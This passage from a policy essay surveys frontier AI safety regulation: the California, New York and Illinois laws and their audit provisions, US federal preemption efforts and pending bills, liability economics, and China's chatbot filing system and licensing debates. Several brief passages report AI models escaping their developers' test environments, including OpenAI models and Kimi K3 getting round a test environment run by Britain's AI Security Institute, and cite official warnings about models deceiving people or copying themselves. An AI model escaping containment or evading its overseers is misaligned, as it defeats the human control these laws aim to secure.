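Newsom called S.B. 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had passed a stricter RAISE Act in 2025. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that Governor Hochul signed a version with lighter duties after pressure from the technology industry. Lawmakers then made the agreed changes in an amending bill. They replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

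New York's law, whose final wording is in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires faster incident reports and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law at the developers' expense. A large developer must file a statement naming its owners and a contact for officials before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This is registration rather than licensing, because the office does not judge the model. The office can write rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting requirements, so New York could require more information without another statute.

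Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third of these laws, S.B. 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later. The framework delay matters little for developers that already publish one in California. The audits are the only requirement that neither California nor New York imposes.

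| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
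| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for the main violations | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one | $1 million, then $3 million for each later one |
| First annual report on incidents due from the state | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot delay the report until its investigation ends.

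### Why audits came and went

Compulsory audits have been added to and dropped from these bills more often than any other provision. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed them from 2028. California's legislature brought the date forward to 2026, and then Newsom vetoed the bill. When Bommasani and colleagues published their report in June 2025, bills in New York and Illinois included annual audits. A month later the same California committee added audits to S.B. 53, starting in 2030, but neither the version Newsom signed in September nor New York's final law includes them.

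Legislators kept adding audits because disclosure is incomplete without them. If a company writes its own safety plan and reports on whether it followed the plan, the public has to trust the company on both. The Assembly committee added audits to S.B. 53 expressly to carry out the California Report's advice on third-party assessment.

The practical objection to requiring audits was that hardly anyone could do them. The committee chose 2030 as the start date to let "the nascent industry of AI auditors" grow, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, also reported a shortage of qualified assessors. Legislators are reluctant to require audits before the auditors exist, but specialist firms have little reason to train them until a law creates demand. Setting a start date some years ahead is a sensible solution, but the bills' dates ranged from 2026 to 2030, which suggests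 that nobody knew how long the industry would need.

Politics mattered too. Andrews attributes the cuts in New York's law to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. In California, two business groups opposed S.B. 53 in July 2025, and the state Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. Annual audits were among the most demanding duties left in the bill, so dropping them was probably one of the concessions needed to pass it.

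Illinois kept its audits and set fairly detailed terms for them. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety. This requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

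Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, but the verification is limited. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or the framework strict enough, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives auditors who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

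Other governments are trying to deal with these problems before requiring audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, and a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license such organisations.

### California's order and recommendations of 2026

California is building the supply of auditors first. Governor Newsom explained in November that he had issued an executive order in September 2026 telling state agencies to speed up work on two new laws. S.B. 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. A.B. 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Compulsory independent oversight of developers is still a proposal.

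The order also convened four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to advise on updating the state's safety laws. Newsom asked the group to look into how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm. The Government Operations Agency consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services, and published its recommendations on 18 November:

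- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, which now write their own.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- They would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified protocols for containing a model and shutting it down. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
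- The state could cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to be more open about how far they automate AI research.

None of these four proposals is law yet, so S.B. 53 still governs frontier safety in California.

The proposals would take California back to S.B. 1047 and in some respects beyond it. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but would normally have let them decide when. Under the proposals, the state could order a shutdown. S.B. 1047's only provision on self-improvement would have required developers to plan for the possibility that someone could use a model to create another dangerous one. A cap on self-improvement would be much harder to write. Officials would need to measure how much of the work on a new model people still do, and a company could dispute almost any figure.

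So far, the case for stricter rules seems to have come more from visible failures than from the reporting system. Newsom's office justified the proposals by citing dozens of escapes by AI models and the companies' push towards self-improvement, before the state's first annual report on incidents under S.B. 53 was due. The theory behind disclosure was that developers would report, the state would learn from the reports and stronger rules would follow. Ziosi and Singer's team can fairly answer that the law is less than a year old.

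### Objections from both sides

People who want stronger rules can point out that a developer can satisfy S.B. 53 with a lax framework as easily as with a strict one. The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company classed as large, and far less for the leading developers, while the EU can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Fines for several violations could add up, but it would take a great many to reach that level.

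A more serious weakness is that S.B. 53 provides little of the verification its supporters promise. It gives no state agency the European Commission's power to demand a developer's test results or examine a model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records law, because legislators found that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but it leaves outsiders with annual summaries that do not name the companies.

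Defenders reply that publishing frameworks lets rivals, researchers and customers compare them and notice when a company weakens one. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith, and safety staff who know a statement is false can go to the Attorney General. These measures improve on voluntary promises, but they work best when a company breaks its commitments and have almost no effect on a company that commits to little.

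The similarity of the three laws enacted so far is a fairly convincing answer to the opposite complaint, that the states have made too many rules. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "an emerging patchwork" of state laws and notes that Illinois went ahead despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share "the same core regulatory template". All three use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and list of topics for the framework. A developer can publish one framework for all of them and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. The remaining burdens are separate filings, two sets of fees and one annual audit, which fall mostly on companies with revenues above $500 million.

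The states have also left room for national rules. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of state incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its Act more broadly, but only if that substitute also required independent audits. California and Illinois have barred their own cities and counties from regulating frontier developers, which suggests that their legislators see some merit in uniformity.

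The patchwork objection will become stronger if California enacts the November proposals. A company can send much the same disclosure document to all three states, but safety standards are harder to reconcile. If California and New York required different safeguards for the same model, the developer would have to meet both or build separate versions. A shutdown ordered by California could also cut off users in every other state.

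## Waiting for evidence of harm: US federal policy and its arguments

The Trump administration has spent much of its second term trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules, and until spring 2026 it offered almost nothing binding in their place. Competition with China is part of the motive. The policy also draws on an older argument that governments regulate new technologies badly when they act early, and that ordinary law can deal with harm when it occurs.

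Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made this argument for longer than most. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to restrict one should first make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on the regulator, whereas the EU's precautionary principle tends to put it on the developer. Thierer also thinks that policies designed around worst-case scenarios prevent the best outcomes, such as new medicines, and that voters rarely notice the loss because they can't see what was never invented.

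Early rules can also preserve early mistakes. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and CSIS recalls that the EU "scrambled" to add them after ChatGPT appeared. The EU managed this in time only because the draft was not yet law. Three US state laws now use the compute threshold that Biden introduced as a stopgap in 2023, although researchers increasingly doubt that training compute is a good measure of danger. Legislators tend to copy existing numbers and seldom find time to replace them.

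Another worry is that safety rules protect the companies they are meant to restrain. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens a start-up more than a company with a large legal department. OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House of Representatives, complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The worry about protecting large companies is a good argument against licensing, but a weaker one against the three state laws, whose heaviest duties do not apply to smaller companies.

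### Resilience and existing law

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more technical argument against regulating models. For example, a user might ask a model to write a persuasive email to a company's employee. The email could be marketing or phishing (an attempt to trick the employee into giving up a password), and the model usually cannot tell which because the text could be the same. An email filter can check the sender's address and the link, so it is better able to stop the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many defences belong downstream, with the people and systems that have information about how the model is being used.

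They also expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools much more slowly than laboratories invent them. That would leave time to respond. They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for example by securing software and strengthening the institutions that deal with fraud. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. In their view, nonproliferation is easily defeated by a single leak or determined competitor, and it concentrates power in the meantime.

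Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and other measures that would produce better evidence, although people often cite them against regulation in general. Much of California's S.B. 53 is compatible with their position. They disagree mainly with people who want a government to decide who may build or release a model.

Focusing on how AI is used works well for phishing, but much less well for the escapes of summer 2026. When an AI agent breaks out of its developer's test environment, only the developer could have prevented it, because there is no customer to regulate and no one has had reason to install a filter.

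Finally, advocates of waiting argue that much of the necessary law already exists. Fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI, and people injured by a defective product can sue its maker. Some writers on the left agree. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why Congress should panic when the government could use existing laws, and suggest that the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic might explain the talk of a slowdown better than safety does. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that she sees support for some new safety requirements. She also expects restraints to build on product liability and export controls.

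### When liability works better than regulation

Whether existing law is enough depends partly on whether the threat of paying for harm makes companies careful. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out when it does in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared the two on four points:

- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability works better, because the company can choose the cheapest effective precaution. A regulator with poor information will demand too much of some firms and too little of others.
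- **Ability to pay.** A company cannot lose more than it owns. If the possible harm exceeds its assets, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak and regulation has the advantage.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. This also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts act only when something has gone wrong, while regulators have to supervise everyone, including firms that would never have caused harm. This favours liability.

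Thierer argues largely from knowledge and administrative cost. AI developers know more about their models than legislators do. The case for early rules rests on the other two points, and simple arithmetic shows how much they matter.

Suppose a precaution costs c and reduces the probability of a harm H from p₀ to p₁. It is worth taking, from society's point of view, if

c < (p₀ − p₁) × H

The company makes a different calculation. It can pay at most A, and there is only a probability q that victims will sue successfully if the harm occurs. A company that cares only about money will take the precaution if

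c < q × (p₀ − p₁) × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.1%. It saves society $90 million in expectation (0.9% of $10 billion), so the company ought to take it. But if the company can pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it just $18 million (0.9% of $2 billion), even if it would certainly lose in court. The company therefore won't spend the $50 million, and society loses $40 million in expected value, the $90 million benefit minus the $50 million cost.

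In this example, liability starts to work once the company has about $5.6 billion to lose, because 0.9% of that is $50 million. Google and Microsoft each make more profit than that in a single quarter. For a $10 billion harm, inability to pay is therefore not a problem with very large developers, but it is still a problem with a start-up that fine-tunes a powerful open model.

The problem returns for larger harms. If every dollar amount in the example were a thousand times larger, a developer that could pay $2 trillion would face a $10 trillion harm and a $50 billion precaution, and would again refuse the precaution. It would still take precautions costing less than $18 billion, which is 0.9% of $2 trillion. Liability would therefore give it good reason to hire more testers, but perhaps not enough reason to delay an important model for a year.

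For rich developers, the chance of escaping a lawsuit is probably the bigger problem. Even a company that could pay $10 billion in damages will skip the $50 million precaution if its chance of being held liable is below about 56%. After a cyberattack, victims would have to discover that the attacker used AI, identify the model, and persuade a court that its developer was at fault even though a criminal chose to attack. They seem unlikely to succeed more than half the time. Some legal scholars want to correct this through liability law. Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for punitive damages in smaller cases where a developer also risked an uninsurable catastrophe, so that it pays for that risk while it still can.

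Shavell concluded that it is often best to use regulation and liability together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability encouraging firms that know more to go further. His model supports waiting only where regulators know little, the harm is limited and victims can find the company responsible. It also treats every harm as a sum of money, which is more reasonable for a crashed server than for a pandemic.

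### Attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to delay AI regulation by the states as well as by the federal government. In 2024, Thierer had suggested a national "learning period" without new AI regulation. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

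America's AI Action Plan, published three weeks later, put pressure on states through federal funding instead. As CSIS describes it, agencies that fund AI projects were to consider a state's regulatory climate and limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The plan also called for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfered with the commission's work. An attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill failed late in 2025, and in December Trump signed an order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It created the task force that challenges state laws and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws".

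A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so to block one, the task force has to convince judges that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order, which suggests that the threats did not deter states much.

Only Congress can override state laws wholesale, and the White House asked it to do so in its recommendations of March 2026. CSIS calls the recommendations a "lean document" with seven pillars, one of which is the override. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, responded within about a week by leading a group of six senators who introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*.

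A federal override of state AI laws is hard to reconcile with the argument for waiting. If legislators lack evidence about which rules work, letting California and Illinois try different ones is an easy way to get it, and CSIS says these experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle. Supporters of an override can reply that AI is a poor subject for local experiments, because a developer sells the same model in every state and the strictest state ends up regulating the whole country. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, says Americans learned from earlier digital technologies that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That is a reason for one national rule but doesn't justify having none, and the 2025 moratorium offered no federal standard in exchange.

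### What changed with Mythos

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. For months, officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to override state safety laws. After the announcement, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order to ensure that models with serious security implications are "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS notes that this was the first time the second Trump administration had explored government review before release. Taken literally, Hassett's standard was stricter than anything in Biden's order.

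Mythos probably had this effect because it met the administration's demand for evidence. The model had already found the vulnerabilities, so nobody needed to extrapolate from a trend or imagine a future system. The administration had also always regarded this kind of danger as the government's business. In its Action Plan, it wanted the government to be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". A foreign intelligence service that used such a model against American networks would also never pay damages in an American court.

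Mythos also tests the case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that automated bug-hunting tends to help defenders, who can search their own software and fix it before anyone attacks. Anthropic's limited release relied on this, but defenders got a head start only because Anthropic chose to give them one.

The June 2026 order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", left that choice with the companies. At about the same time, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. The government can therefore examine models from most of the leading American developers without a statute, but only while those developers cooperate.

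Outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review is. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that the White House gave a handful of technology companies a high-level description of its review framework but did not publish the specifics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter demanding that the government release them, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It is sensible to keep the details of a cyberattack test secret, but there is little reason to withhold what happens when a model fails.

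About eleven days after the order, on 12 June, the administration took a much more forceful step by issuing an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. CSIS treats the order and the directive as part of the same response to Mythos. The directive was compulsory and restricted models before anyone had shown that they had caused harm, so it meets the ordinary definition of a pre-emptive rule. State and EU safety laws concern whether the developer has made a model safe enough, while an export control concerns who may use it. The directive therefore does not address misuse by American criminals or the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

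### The bills before Congress

Mythos and the incidents that followed also changed the debate in Congress, which is now mainly about what kind of federal law to pass. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought its sweeping override made it "net-negative as written". Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law that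 same week, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, replaced the draft in July. Obernolte introduced it with five cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, and a revised version followed in November. The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), provides for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier models. Developers' duties increase with their size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

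The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license outside auditors. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, one of which would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. California has no such minimum. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's, covering any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt, and any loss of control.

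On these points the July bill is stricter than S.B. 53. But it would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws, and according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it contains "not one word" of the whistleblower protection that the earlier draft had offered to the whole industry. The bill depends on information from inside companies, yet an employee who reported a danger to the Under Secretary could lose their job for it.

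Other proposals would give the government more direct powers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require the most advanced developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The two men introduced it in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped.
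- The Secure AI Development Act, announced that month by Sen. Warner's office (2026), would create a compulsory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. Incident reporting would stay voluntary. Mark Warner is a Virginia Democrat.
- A draft under negotiation in the Senate in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
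- Another Senate measure that month would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

The Senate draft comes closest to the mixture Shavell recommended. Its duty of care would legally require developers to take reasonable precautions but let them choose which ones. The power to block a release would cover cases in which damages would come too late. The draft's effect would depend largely on who could sue for a breach and how much evidence the government would need to block a model.

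The hardest question in these negotiations is whether a federal law should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a floor, with binding safety standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add more. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed similar standards, including mandatory rules, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026). Londono accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides the states.

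A floor protects the public better if Congress writes a weak law. It would also let California go ahead with the shutdown powers Newsom proposed in November. A ceiling makes more sense if the federal law is strong and Congress can keep it up to date. Congress has not yet passed any frontier safety law, so states have little reason to trust that it would revise one promptly.

### After the midterms

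Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Any bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. This applies to the FRONTIER Act and the others above, the SAFE AI Act, and a bill by Schatz and Warner. Congress has little time left to pass any of them this year.

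Senate Democrats are debating how to establish guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed a select committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Bernie Sanders wants to pause advanced AI. In the House, Moran is founding an AI safety caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. The public seems to be ahead of Congress, since 91% of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI.

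In *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz argues that Congress should write safety rules now, before something "horrifying" happens. Few of the bills' sponsors in either party still defend waiting for a disaster, but that does not make a law likely. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Trump has asked for an override of state laws since the start of the debate, and would probably demand one in return for his signature. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

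## Approval before release: China's filing system and licensing proposals

The laws now in force in Europe and the United States let developers decide whether to release a model. Some governments and researchers think certain systems should need state approval or registration before the public can use them. China has required this since 2023. American companies and academics proposed licences for the most powerful models that same year, but the idea lost support and began to regain it only after Mythos.

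### Who has to file in China

China's system is based on the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. According to AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything. It can probably also publish the weights for foreigners to download, because the Measures regulate services.

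Only some public services have to file. An April 2023 draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final text requires an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). The phrase comes from older rules for services such as forums and chat groups, where people can spread opinions or organise. In practice it covers most public chatbots. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes Chinese rule-making as a process of repeated revisions involving officials, academics and companies, and the narrowing fits that account.

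The procedure has worked much like approval from the start, although officials call it *bei'an*, usually translated as "filing", which normally means putting something on record, a milder requirement than a licence. Baidu ran its chatbot Ernie Bot as a limited trial from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after the regulator cleared it.

### From self-test to filing number

A company that wants to launch a chatbot first assesses it. The details are in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), by the standards committee TC260, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The company compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 2,000 test questions. It also writes two sets of at least 500 questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. Its samples then have to reach these marks:

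| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

Without the last test, a model that refused every question could do well on the third. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so it cannot simply avoid sensitive subjects.

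The company sends its assessment to the CAC's provincial office with supporting documents, including the keyword list and test questions. Officials there review the file, try out the service and pass the case to the national CAC, which completes the filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this a "dual filing" system in the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* because the provider must also file its algorithm under separate rules. An app that simply calls another company's filed model needs only a local registration. Either way, the provider must show users the model's name and number.

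After launch, the provider must stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct it and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can make the provider explain its training data and algorithms. Officials can suspend a service for serious violations and call for technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

The register had 302 services at the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had 1,245, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign companies also file. Apple completed a filing in November to extend its AI service to tablets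 and laptops, according to a headline carried in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

Many products that break the rules still reach the public. The law firm Merits & Tree's digest *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the first phase of a government clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products.

### Political content and severe risks

Most of the filing tests concern what a chatbot says. TC260 listed 31 risks for companies to test for. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or harming the nation's image, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are mainly commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Companies must list at least 200 forbidden keywords for each of the eight "core socialist values" risks, more than for any other kind.

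The 31 risks do not include a model helping with a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, or escaping human control. TC260 did ask providers to pay attention to malware, chemical and biological weapons, and models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test for any of these. By contrast, signatories to the EU's Code have to evaluate their largest models for such dangers. A Chinese service can also give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 general questions and still pass. That pass mark may be good enough for inaccurate or offensive text, but it would be far too lax for instructions on making a pathogen.

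China's later binding rules are also mostly about content and use. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material under measures that the CAC issued jointly with other agencies, according to Morrison Foerster. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a clause on AI. The clause adds no specific duties for developers, but the newsletter interprets it as a signal of continued official attention. China still has no general AI law, though its planning agency called in July 2026 for faster work on one.

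China discusses severe AI risks mainly in official guidance. TC260 has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024, under the CAC's direction. The first version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) recounts. The second added a principle of preventing loss of control. The third, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement and might advance faster than humans can foresee or control.

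Companies do not have to follow the framework, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed for *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and naming "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

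How much weight officials give to these dangers is unclear. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models, but the concerns Chen (2026) mentions in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* are data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got round a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, an ability that the 2024 filing tests do not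 cover.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed another kind of approval, for exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concluded that the draft was "not the end of open weight".

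### Licensing proposals outside China

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought licensing to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Later that month Microsoft proposed licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included a licensing body in their outline for a federal law.

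*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest argument. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield, who now advises Governor Newsom on California's safety laws. They described three problems:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may discover them only after release.
- Nobody knows how to reliably prevent a released model from causing harm.
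- Capabilities spread quickly through theft, imitation and open publication.

If all three are true, a government that waits for harm may no longer be able to control the capability. The paper therefore called for safety standards, including risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release. It also called for registration and reporting, so that regulators can see what companies are building, and for a way to enforce the standards. The two main enforcement options it considered were penalties imposed by a supervisory authority and a licence requirement for releasing, and perhaps developing, a frontier model.

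Legislators adopted much of this but not the licensing requirement. Even S.B. 1047 would not have required developers to get permission before releasing a model. OpenAI's position changed. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that September with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would have barred developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. It did not require a good test result for release. Congress has not passed it.

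Since Mythos, several proposals have again come close to licensing. The Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. A power to block is still weaker than a licence, because the developer can release the model unless officials act in time.

### The case for approval and the objections

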